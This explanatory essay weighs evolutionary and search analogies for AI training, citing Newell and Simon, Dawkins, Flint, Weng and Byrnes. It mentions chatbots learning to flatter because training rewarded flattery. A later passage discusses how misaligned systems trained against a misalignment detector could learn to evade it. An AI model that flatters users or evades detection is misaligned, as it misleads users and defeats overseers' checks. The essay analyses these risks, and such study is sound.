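# Is AI Development a Generate-and-Select Search? What Evolutionary Analogies Explain and Where They Fail

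## Generate-and-test, natural selection and gradient descent

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a training procedure that automatically adjusts the weights using data. They then test the resulting system, revise it, and sometimes abandon it. At a high level, this process looks like natural selection, or like trial-and-error search in computer science, and people have used both comparisons to explain why the systems work and to guess how they will behave. Others object that training is a calculation that engineers run to achieve a goal they have chosen, and that describing it as evolution is inaccurate.

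The dispute is hard to settle while its terms are loosely defined. They come from AI research on search, from evolutionary biology and from the mathematics of training.

### Generators and tests

Generate-and-test is a search in which a generator produces candidates and a test determines which ones to keep. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, based their account of problem solving on these two parts. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they wrote that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test.

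The standard example in Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* is a combination safe. If the lock is well made, the only way to open it is to try one combination after another. The person at the dial is the generator, the safe is the test, and a failed attempt gives no information about what to try next. Bennett and Dietterich call this the "naive" form of generate-and-test because nearly all the knowledge about the problem is in the test. A programmer can improve it by moving some of that knowledge into the generator, which then stops producing candidates that were bound to fail.

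To solve 5x + 2 = 3x + 10, one could substitute random numbers into the equation, or subtract 3x from both sides, subtract 2, and divide by 2 to get 4. Newell and Simon counted the algebraic method as search too, since each expression comes from modifying the one before, but they remarked that "though there were a few trials, there was no error". They also noted that chess programs of the time grew search trees of up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because grandmasters mostly considered moves that were likely to matter.

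Generate-and-test covers both safe-cracking and algebra, so we learn little from calling a process generate-and-test until we know how well informed its generator is. The important case for the comparison with evolution is blind variation, which is produced without information about which changes will help. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats generate-and-test as another name for what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "blind variation and selective retention". This loses a distinction, because Campbell's variation is blind by definition and a generator in Newell and Simon's sense need not be.

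### What natural selection requires

Evolution fits the scheme easily enough. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, names genetic mutation and the crossover of chromosomes as its main generators and natural selection as its test. Biologists usually ask for something more exact. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

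1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a text in the philosophy of biology, reads a later version of Lewontin's list as an if-then statement. The statement does not specify which things in the world meet the conditions.

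The list is deliberately short. Any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do, including culture, so genes are not required. Nor is a struggle over scarce food. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided one strain divides faster. But the conditions do exclude some systems that vary. On the view of the origin of life that Lewontin reports, the earliest complex molecules formed in great variety in dilute solution, but none served as a template for copies of itself. Without copying there was no heredity, and so no natural selection.

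### Single-step and cumulative selection

Heredity matters because it lets small gains add up. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) distinguishes single-step selection from cumulative selection. Waves sorting pebbles by size on a beach are an example of single-step selection, which happens once and carries nothing over from earlier tries. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last.

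Dawkins illustrates this with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It has 28 characters, each with 27 possibilities (26 capital letters and a space). A monkey typing 28 characters at random has a 1 in 27^28 chance of producing it, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to reach the phrase by guessing.

He then changed the program. It still began with a random string, but now it copied that string many times with occasional random errors, picked the copy closest to the target, however slight the resemblance, and bred the next generation from it. The first run had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL after 30 generations and hit the target in generation 43. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations.

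Dawkins did not report how many copies he made per generation or how often errors occurred, so the number of strings tried in his 43 generations is unknown. Wesley Elsberry, in *The “Weasel” Saga*, rebuilt the program with 250 copies per generation and a 1 in 27 chance of redrawing each character. One run took 41 generations, or 10,250 strings, about 36 orders of magnitude fewer than blind guessing would need.

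Elsberry's arithmetic also shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a string of L characters already has C of them right, there are K symbols, and the program redraws each character with probability μ. The expected change in the number of correct characters, in a single copy, is

μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K

For a string that is half right (C = 14) at Elsberry's error rate, the expected change is about −0.5. The average copy is slightly worse than its parent, so progress depends on picking the best of 250 copies. If μ is 1, the program redraws every character, which removes inheritance and makes the program equivalent to single-step guessing. The expected change is then about −13, because the average copy loses almost everything the parent had right.

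Even if AI development closely resembled evolution, it would not follow that its products are chance assemblies, meaning working systems whose parts came together by luck and were kept because the whole passed tests. Mutation supplies an element of chance in evolution, but survival from one generation to the next is far from random. People sometimes overlook this and object to Darwin by calculating the odds against a complex molecule forming by luck. One of the four chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, has 146 links drawn from 20 kinds of amino acid, which allows about 10^190 arrangements. The number is right, but Dawkins replies that it is the improbability of hitting on haemoglobin in a single step, which Darwin's theory does not propose.

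The weasel program's main limit, as Dawkins himself points out, is that it scores every string against a distant, fixed target, while living things face only the short-term test of surviving and reproducing. Neural-network training usually has a fixed measure of success, so in this respect the program is closer to training than to biology. The program also gives credit for each correct letter. Cumulative selection would not help open a good safe, because nothing shows that a combination is nearly correct. Even with partial credit, a search that proceeds by small improvements can stop at a solution that is not the best. Simon compares it to walking uphill in California until there is no higher ground nearby, which may leave the walker on Nob Hill in San Francisco instead of on Mount Whitney.

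### A step of gradient descent

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying them by weights, adding up the results, and passing the sums through simple functions, usually in many layers. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent computes how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

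Suppose a model with two weights, w1 and w2, predicts w1 × a + w2 × b, where a and b are the inputs. One training example has a = 2, b = 1 and a correct answer of 10. The weights start at w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, so the prediction is 5. The error is also 5, and squaring it gives a loss of 25.

Raising w1 by 0.01 raises the prediction to 5.02 and cuts the loss to about 24.80, a fall of roughly 20 per unit of w1. Raising w2 by 0.01 instead cuts the loss to about 24.90, or roughly 10 per unit. Calculus gives the exact slopes, −20 and −10, without anyone testing the changes. Together, these slopes make up the gradient.

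The algorithm now moves each weight against its slope, by an amount equal to the slope times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

| | w1 | w2 | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| After one step | 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| After two steps | 2.5 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 1.56 |

Both weights moved at once, and w1 moved twice as far because it had twice the effect. A learning rate of 0.2 would have made the step too large. The first prediction would have overshot the answer and reached 15, leaving the loss at 25.

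Large networks have billions of weights, and each training step averages the loss over a batch of examples. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the slope of that loss with respect to every weight together. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) describes this as freeing people from tuning weights by trial and error.

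Like cumulative selection, gradient descent starts each step from the result of the last. Otherwise it looks more like solving an equation than trying combinations on a safe. It adjusts a single set of weights instead of selecting among varied copies, and it computes the direction of each step before taking it. Ordinary gradient descent also keeps the new weights even when a step increases the loss, so the loss does not serve as a test for accepting or rejecting them. The contrast is less absolute than the toy example makes it look, because averaged random mutations are mathematically linked to gradients.

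### How developers make a current model

Making a language model takes more than a single run of gradient descent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a sequence of training stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint (its saved weights).

Developers run small experiments before the expensive training run. The K2-Horizon developers fitted a rule for setting the learning rate across models of different sizes. They chose their mix of training data by predicting how a full-size model would score on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), rather than relying on scores from small trials. Pretraining follows these experiments. It is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Some models in the K2-Horizon family trained on about 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of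 words).

Developers used to go straight from pretraining to post-training, the later training that shapes a pretrained model with examples, ratings or rewards. *PRISM* (2026), a study of seven open models, reports that leading developers now add a stage in between, called mid-training, which uses better and more specialised data. In the PRISM experiments, adding science to a mid-training mix of mathematics and code changed the average score by 3 to 6 points, while changing the mix used in later reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, changed it by less than 2 points. *PRISM* treats these data choices as design decisions, and people make them before the run starts.

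Post-training has become a series of steps. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes "increasingly elaborate training pipelines" that include supervised learning from examples, optimisation against preferences and reinforcement learning.

In *K2-Horizon*, the developers then used evaluation more to diagnose faults than to eliminate bad candidates. Tests showed that the model coped badly with unfamiliar formats for agent software (the programs that let a model use tools), so the developers added a round of training on demonstrations to fix that. Their small models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training, so they trained them further on examples taken from those loops. In neither case did they discard the model and draw another because of the fault. At the end, a developer does decide whether to release or reject the model, but only some of the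 possible outcomes look like selection, because rejection can mean more repair, a return to an earlier checkpoint, or shelving the model.

### Three levels of selection

A claim that selection produces AI systems could be about the weights within one training run, the candidate models within one laboratory, or the methods in use across the field. Each version of the claim has to be judged separately. Lewontin similarly argued that his three conditions could apply to molecules, cells, populations and species as well as to individuals, but he observed that there was a great deal of theory about selection above and below the individual and almost no direct evidence of it.

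Within a training run, each version of the weights inherits from the previous one, with changes. But there seem to be no rival versions that leave different numbers of descendants. Anyone who claims that selection occurs here has to find competing variants inside the network or show that the gradient calculation does what selection would do.

Developers in a laboratory do produce rival candidates, such as trial runs, checkpoints and alternative data mixes, and drop some of them. The open questions are how many candidates there were, how much they differed, and how much of the final model's ability came from choosing among them.

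Kaznatcheev and Kording claim that the field as a whole meets all three conditions. They treat the papers and code from each year of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as one generation. Methods vary, authors take traits from earlier papers, and some traits spread while others fade. In their example, tanh, one of the simple functions used inside a network, gives way to a newer one called ReLU. They concede that the account is qualitative and that the unit of inheritance is still unidentified. They apply evolution only to the methods, not to the weights, and compare training a network by backpropagation to an organism's development from its genes. Their account of the field is therefore compatible with the view that no selection takes place inside a training run.

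## The case that AI development is a search by selection

People who describe AI development as a search by selection usually begin by noting how little anyone decides about the inside of a finished network. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted." In the chapter's online material, they argue that AIs are code running on computers but are unlike handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people make about human inventions.

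*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online supplement, puts the point more strongly. It says the human role in AI development is "that of natural selection", whereas an engineer designs a machine for a purpose from first principles. On this account, people make AIs "stumble blindly around until they find structures and strategies" that produce the wanted behaviour, without knowing what those structures and strategies are.

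Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. Understanding winter and planning for it would take a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive many winters before any animal had one. But squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived slightly more often, and over time the instinct became a compulsion. They think gradient descent works similarly, strengthening whichever mechanisms most easily improve behaviour straight away. They suggest this is partly why chatbots flatter people. Training often rewarded flattery, so the models acquired something like an urge to flatter. A designer might instead have tried to build in a goal of helping the user and let praise follow from that.

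In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". "Blindly" can't mean here what it means in "blind variation", because they acknowledge on the same page that gradient descent calculates a slope for every parameter, which is information about which changes will help. The two processes are alike in that neither uses a description of the mechanism it is producing. Gradient descent requires the slope of the loss but no theory of how the network will do its task, and the engineers who run it don't need one either.

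Yudkowsky and Soares also concede several differences between the two:

- **Information.** The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations.
- **Simplicity.** With so little room in the genome, natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply. They suggest that real friendliness evolved in humans partly because it was a simple way of looking friendly. A network has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so gradient descent need not find the same solution.
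- **Reach.** Natural selection can try whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent fills in the numbers on a fixed skeleton of network operations.
- **Task.** Current AIs learn to imitate human text and solve artificial problems. They don't have to survive and find mates in a band of hunter-gatherers.

They advise using biological analogies sparingly and conclude from these differences that AIs will be less like humans than a simple evolutionary comparison would suggest. But engineers chose the operations in the fixed skeleton and know what each one computes, so the word "grown" in their slogan describes the weights better than it describes the whole system.

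Holly Elmore, who holds a PhD in evolutionary biology and campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar case in *AI is found, not designed*. She writes that engineers craft "the process to find AI minds" rather than the minds themselves. She describes each training run as a search through all possible settings of trillions of parameters, and calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent" because both climb step by step from wherever they are. But a run examines only one path and leaves nearly all of those settings unvisited. As Elmore explains, there are far too many to test them all, so developers follow the local slope.

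*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, keeps the evolutionary comparison but replaces natural selection with selective breeding. A dog breeder has a goal, as an AI developer does, and can pursue it for generations without knowing which genes produce the wanted trait. In this analogy, developers steer the process but still cannot explain how the resulting system works.

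### Search, design and trust

Not knowing how a system works matters most when someone has to decide whether to rely on it. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint treats this as the main difference between two ways of engineering. In design, people build an artefact from materials they understand. In search, they specify an objective function (a rule for scoring candidates), set up a process that evaluates many artefacts, and take the highest-scoring one.

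Flint's account of design depends on what he calls a helpful story, "a story about an artifact that is both simple and accurate". An artefact together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. For example, a programmer using a database can think in terms of rows and tables and ignore how the bits are arranged in memory. An artefact is comprehensible if it is an abstraction layer made from comprehensible parts, joined by only a limited amount of extra construction. A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even though botanists have studied trees for centuries.

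Designers get such artefacts by alternating between constructing something that works and factorising it, which means rearranging it into parts that each have a simple description. In Flint's view, search involves construction without factorisation. He counts gradient descent as search, with computing the loss and its gradient as the evaluation and moving the weights a little as the construction. Nothing in that loop rewards a tidy internal structure, and most possible programs are tangled, so he expects a search that ignores comprehensibility to produce a tangled program.

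He illustrates the consequence with sorting. Suppose someone who has never studied sorting algorithms needs a program that sorts lists of integers, and a single wrong output would kill many living beings. The programmer could write it in Python or train a neural network. Conditions for training are nearly ideal, because the correct answer is always known, training examples are unlimited, and the programmer understands the full range of possible inputs. The trained network then sorts every test list correctly.

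Flint would still not deploy it, because the network may fail on longer lists or larger integers than those in the tests. To trust it in all cases, he would go through it layer by layer, watch how it handled each number, write ordinary code for the pieces he understood, and try to work up to the whole. He would be trying to recover the story that a designer would have produced along the way. He compares this with aircraft approval, where the US regulator relies on both test flights and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. He thinks black-box testing, which checks outputs without looking inside, is enough only for simple artefacts.

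AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares a model's weights to DNA. Nobody can read a person's DNA and predict how that person will behave across a wide range of conditions, and AI engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behaviour.

Flint also discusses work that makes the contrast less stark. Chris Olah and colleagues examined image-classifying networks and found parts they could understand, such as curve detectors that combine into circle detectors, and a dog's head assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Flint thought that decomposing a whole network was a long way off. His example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin complicates the claim that search itself makes things opaque. Her laboratory uses algorithms that search for the best possible rule list, a short series of if-then conditions that anyone can read.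 Flint replies that some tools, however good, are too complex to understand on sight and need an accurate manual. That seems right, but it implies that the opacity comes from searching among large neural networks without requiring a readable result, rather than from search itself.

### Trial and error as a general method

A broader version of the view treats nearly all of AI as trial and error. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, start from Donald Campbell's claim, later called universal Darwinism, that variation and selection are the only source of new knowledge in both science and biology. Their version is a generate-and-test loop that repeats until the problem is solved well enough or nothing improves.

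They drop two of the usual requirements, random variation and inheritance. A search can therefore try every option, or use a rule of thumb to try only the promising ones. Campbell's example of a search without inheritance was a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that meets an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it finds a way through, where the direction that works inherits nothing from those that failed.

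Under this definition, Nielson and Elton find variation and selection throughout a standard AI textbook, in programs that plan routes, choose moves in games and solve logic problems. They describe deep learning as two nested loops. The outer loop sets the weights at random and tries a set of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. The inner loop runs gradient descent until improvement stops, and then the outer loop tries other settings. Nielson and Elton also cite evidence that large networks with random weights already contain smaller networks that perform well, which makes training look more like a search among existing candidates.

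Nielson and Elton also report exceptions. Naive Bayes, a simple classification method, applies a fixed probability formula to the data. It gets roughly 20% of handwritten digits wrong on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.21% for a deep-learning model. They argue that even with Naive Bayes, people choose the statistical model by trial and error.

Their other exception is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A computer can do this by gradient descent, which they count as evolutionary, or by solving the normal equations, which they don't. When there is one best line, both methods find it, given enough steps of gradient descent. So we can't tell whether luck played a part just from knowing that variation and selection, in their sense of the words, produced a line.

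Such a wide definition supports the claim that AI development is a search. But it makes both blindness and inheritance optional, so it loses the distinctions we would need to judge how much of the result is due to chance.

### Selecting the luckiest network

Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gives luck a much larger role. In *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (2021), he alleges that deep-learning researchers train many networks, each from different random weights, and report only the luckiest one. He calls this step post-selection, and objects that most papers never mention it and that it favours whoever can afford to train and discard the most networks. He likens it to a teacher colluding with an examining body to publish one pupil's result and cover up the rest.

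Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for a final check. Weng objects that the researchers usually have all three. If they choose a network by its score on the test set, the test set has become part of training, even though it was never used to adjust any network's weights.

Weng (2023), in *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading*, argues that luck can enter through the division of the data, the initial weights and the hyperparameters. In his example, ten hyperparameters with three values each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, and 20 random starts for each bring the total to about 1.2 million networks. Real projects may train far fewer. Weng reads one published project as having trained at least 20 networks and another at least 10,000.

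He then constructs a program that has learned almost nothing and still gets a perfect score. It memorises the training data. Given a new item, it copies the label of the most similar memorised item if the two are close enough, and otherwise picks a label at random. If the score disappoints, the experimenter runs the program again with a new random seed (the number that determines its random choices). Suppose there are l possible labels and k items that the program has to guess. The chance of guessing them all correctly in one run is 1/l^k, and the chance that n runs all fail is

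(1 − 1/l^k)^n

which approaches zero as n grows. With unlimited runs, the experimenter will eventually be able to report zero errors.

The result is correct, and it is a good reason for researchers to disclose how many systems they tried. But it is a much weaker explanation of how real networks get their scores. With 10 labels and 5 guessed items, a perfect run takes about 100,000 attempts on average, but with 100 guessed items it takes about 10^100. Weng's program guesses, like the person at the safe, so choosing among 20 or even 10,000 networks would still leave it far from a perfect score.

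*Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024) extends the charge to large language models, including ChatGPT, because programmers tune the models' settings by hand. Weng compares a researcher who reports only the best network to someone who reports only the winning lottery ticket. According to his "Lost Luck" theorem, the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on future data as any other network in the group, and the best estimate of that error is the group's average. He therefore wants researchers to report the average error of every network they trained, along with the best, the worst and the quartiles.

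Part of this is standard statistics. If 20 networks each have a long-run error rate of 10% and are tested on 1,000 validation cases, with independent errors, the best will typically score around 8.2%, and that advantage will vanish on new data. But the theorem treats the networks as interchangeable, so that every difference between them is luck. If one network has a long-run error rate of 10% and another 50%, a test on 1,000 cases will almost certainly identify the better one, and it will remain better on new data. Only measurement can show how much networks from different starts and settings differ beyond luck, and Weng's argument is theoretical. His 2023 paper does not cover evidence about particular projects, and the 2024 paper contains no new experiments.

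### The chance-assembly argument

These claims can be combined into an argument that a very capable AI would be a chance assembly. It goes further than "grown, not crafted" or Flint's distinction does, and it requires six premises:

1. Nobody specifies the mechanism. Developers choose the data, the skeleton of the network and the loss, and an algorithm sets the weights. (Opacity)
2. Nobody can read the finished weights well enough to check how the system works. (Opacity)
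3. The tests measure only behaviour, in a limited number of cases. (Testing)
4. Many different mechanisms would pass those tests, including some that would fail elsewhere. (Testing)
5. Developers keep the first system that passes. (Testing)
6. Before the test, nothing made a working mechanism more likely than a useless one. (Luck)

The conclusion is that the parts of the system came together by luck and that developers kept it because the whole passed.

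A shorter version of the argument uses only premises 1, 3 and 5, which say that nobody specified the mechanism, the test covers only behaviour, and the first system to pass is the one in use. The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 6. Nobody specified the squirrel's hoarding instinct, and winter selected squirrels only by their behaviour, yet the instinct didn't come together by chance, because the selection was cumulative. Yudkowsky and Soares's own example therefore counts against inferring luck from selection.

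Weng comes closest to supplying premise 6, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. He holds that a network's luck on the validation set does not carry over to new data. If so, an AI that continued to do well on new and varied problems would be unlikely to have passed by luck in his sense. Developers might still have obtained it through a lucky set of starting weights, but that kind of luck is compatible with a mechanism that works reliably.

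Premise 5 is less damaging than it sounds, because keeping the first system that passes can be a reasonable policy. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) describes developers who have a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Of 1,000 systems, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass, while 900 would be misaligned and 90 of those would also pass. If the developers train one system after another and keep the first that passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% without the test.

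In a much bleaker example from the same post, only 1% of systems are aligned and aligned systems are just twice as likely to pass, so the chance that a passing system is aligned rises to only about 2%. The result depends on how common aligned systems are among the candidates and how well the test separates them from misaligned ones. It also depends on developers using the test only at the end. If they train the system to pass it, and a misaligned system needs only a small change in its weights to pass, the post predicts that the chance in its earlier example would stay near 10%, because training would mostly teach misaligned systems to escape detection.

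The post acknowledges that this is a simplification, since developers usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next and aim for the highest score they can get, not just a pass. A reader commented that the ideas on the list are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If alignment is easy, many may work, but if it is hard, perhaps none will, and discarding failures and trying again would then achieve little.

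Luck, opacity and weak testing can each occur without the others:

| Case | Did luck produce it? | Is the mechanism unknown? | Could it pass the test and fail later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe opened by trying random combinations | Yes | No | No |
| A guessing program rerun until it makes no errors | Yes | No | Yes |
| A readable rule list found by a computer search | No | No | Yes |
| A neural network trained to sort integers | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

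The safe depends on luck more purely than any other case in the table, and its test is conclusive, since a combination that opens the door is the right one. The sorting network is the case that worries Flint, and it would worry him just as much if training led to that network from every possible starting point. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning does not depend on luck either. They fear that training will reliably find mechanisms that nobody intended and nobody can recognise. If premise 6 were false, the chance-assembly argument would fail, but their warning would still stand. Methods for reading a network's weights would do more to answer them than disproving premise 6 would, because developers could then check a system's mechanism directly, however it was found.

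## The case that AI is engineered and taught rather than selected

People who reject the comparison with natural selection point out that people make many of the decisions that shape an AI system. Engineers write the training code, choose the loss function and design the network's layers. Most of what a language model learns comes from text that people wrote. On this view, selection explains little about what the system can do, because engineering and teaching already account for it.

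Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, has argued this at length. He is predicting how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and reason across fields as people do, so his argument applies only indirectly to current language models.

### Three ingredients of the evolution analogy

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, starts from two pairs of algorithms. When engineers train a network to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm takes in the screen and outputs moves, while the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In the history of the brain, the brain's own processing is the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one. The likeness tempts people to expect AGI to arrive in the same way. Byrnes breaks that expectation into three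 ingredients:

1. Outer and inner: people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner one.
2. Outer as lead designer: the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the programmers can't tell from the result what method it uses.
3. Inner as AGI: the finished inner algorithm is the AGI, and it works without the outer one. A person who meets a hard question doesn't ask for a few generations of descendants to work on it.

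Byrnes denies only that AGI will combine all three. If the outer algorithm does not do most of the design, it only searches automatically over a few settings inside an algorithm that people designed and can read, and he finds it quite plausible that AGI projects will use such searches. He would therefore not count Nielson and Elton's outer loop, which tries one set of hyperparameters after another, as evolution. He also thinks the outer algorithm will likely keep running while the AGI works, because he believes people learn that way, and someone who stopped updating what they knew during a conversation would be like an amnesiac.

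He prefers a comparison he calls "genome = code". The human genome corresponds to the source code for training and running a network, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thought and behaviour correspond to the trained network. He calls this "intelligent design, not evolution" because engineers write the source code, whereas evolution produced the genome.

In Byrnes's picture, engineers design the learning algorithm, which is the counterpart of the genome. A genome doesn't spell out what an adult knows, and Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone designs what a trained network learns. So he can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody wrote the mechanisms in the weights. He disagrees with the idea that an automated search will also invent the learning algorithm that makes a system generally intelligent.

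### Why people would design the learning algorithm

Byrnes supports this with two "outside views", forecasts based on how similar cases have gone. One concerns machines that imitate living things. Evolution produced animals that flap their wings, but engineers who wanted a flapping machine studied how animals fly, worked on aerodynamics, used whatever tools they had, and tested and revised. They didn't run many generations of automated search over body plans. He says the same of robots, the Wright brothers and artificial photosynthesis, where he knows of automated search only for narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular spot. He counts trial and error as part of engineering.

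In his other outside view, Byrnes says that people invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers will have heard of. These include convolutional networks, which suit images, and temporal-difference learning, which uses a program's later predictions of reward to correct its earlier ones. Image recognition therefore fits the case for engineering, even though engineers left that job to an automated search, because the algorithms that produced the image classifiers were designed by people.

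He thinks this division of labour makes sense because automated design works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but it relies on a few general principles, such as "if you've seen something, it's likely that you'll see it again".

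Slow trials also limit how much information a search can gain. If a candidate learning algorithm needs a month to show what it can learn, ten years of trials run one after another would give 120 results. Byrnes expects such a search to yield only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a human design but not to invent one. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, adds that even relatively ambitious published searches for learning algorithms explore a space of about 100 bits, while a 10-kilobyte source file has 80,000. He also expects that programmers would look at each result, form a hypothesis and run a small test rather than wait for the search to finish.

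Byrnes's last argument is that methods found by training run inefficiently. A computer carries out nearly the same operations for every network with a given layout, mostly multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), whatever the weights are. If training led to a method that involved sorting a list, the network would have to sort by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than ordinary sorting code. People who understood the method could write an efficient version, which Byrnes thinks might run orders of magnitude faster. But a developer with enough computing power to tolerate the inefficiency may still succeed by search.

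### Learning from a prompt

Language models are the hardest case for Byrnes. A user can put a few worked examples of a new task into a prompt, and the model will often do the next one correctly, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Engineers wrote gradient descent and applied it to predicting text, and the resulting network had a second way of learning that nobody wrote. All three of Byrnes's ingredients seem to be present on a small scale.

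Byrnes addressed this in an update to his 2021 essay. He granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is in a sense a learning algorithm, because it "sorta" learns things in the earlier of its 96 layers and applies them in the later ones. He also granted that an automated search had developed it. But he didn't count it as an exception, because he doubted that this type of learning would be sufficient for AGI.

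That answer preserves the forecast but weakens the evidence for it. Before GPT-3, he could cite a record with no exceptions. Now the record covers only the learning algorithms he considers the right type, and nobody can check whether he has chosen correctly until somebody builds an AGI. But GPT-3 also supports his case in one respect, because a simple learning algorithm that people wrote, with a very simple objective, learned a common-sense model of the world. He asks why anyone would conclude from this that AGI must be beyond algorithms of this kind.

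He worries most about the possibility of a model that already has extensive knowledge when it starts work and can then extend it indefinitely by itself. He says his case against this is probably the weakest step in that part of his argument, and he gives two reasons for doubt.

Suppose developers train a model by giving it a biology textbook and a quiz. It can pass by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, so the more it knows, the less the training rewards learning. Evolution avoided this conflict because the human genome has little room for facts, which left the brain to learn them. Byrnes's other reason is that the two methods would duplicate each other. Gradient descent has to build up knowledge in the weights, and the trained network would then have to do the same job in a different way, using its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.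 Byrnes expects developers to get the outer method working and then leave it running.

The textbook conflict doesn't arise with every kind of text, though. A novel introduces characters that the model can't have learned about from other texts, so training it to predict the later chapters rewards it for learning about them from the earlier ones. This may be part of why ordinary pretraining produced in-context learning at all. It doesn't show how far such learning can go, which is what Byrnes's more recent arguments are mostly about.

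### Byrnes in 2025 and 2026

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he stood by his main prediction that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he allowed that he could be wrong. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that start out random and learn, and he argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome. Nobody has worked out how the cortex learns, but he guesses that if somebody does, one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level. This forecast follows the "genome = code" analogy, in which people write a short program that then learns for a long time.

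In February 2026, Byrnes told the podcaster Liron in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he had been wrong to describe the limits of language models as a "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, since they keep improving at chess, but they aren't good at everything. He also said that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have been surprised by how powerful language models had become. He still described them as "primarily powered by imitative learning". Developers train the models on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and in a familiar sort of situation the models output the useful thing that a person did next.

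This is the strongest form of the claim that AI is taught, because if imitation explains most of what these models can do, then people already had those abilities and training only transferred them. Reinforcement learning fits this account less well, since it rewards results whether or not any person produced them first. When a reader of the 2026 essay raised this point, Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between claims about imitation and claims about language models in general.

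The essay itself is about what imitation can't transfer. Byrnes considers a language-model-style network trained to imitate a game-playing program that starts from random weights and improves over a million rounds. He accepts that imitation can capture what a learner does at a given stage. But once developers freeze the imitator's weights, it would have to continue the program's improvement using activations alone, while the program itself changed its weights at every step. He thinks no practical network could do this.

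Byrnes uses linear algebra as his test case. Developers would remove every trace of the subject from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask questions that went beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, and the model would have to work through the whole chain of new ideas again each time it produced a word. He said that nobody had tried the experiment as of March 2026.

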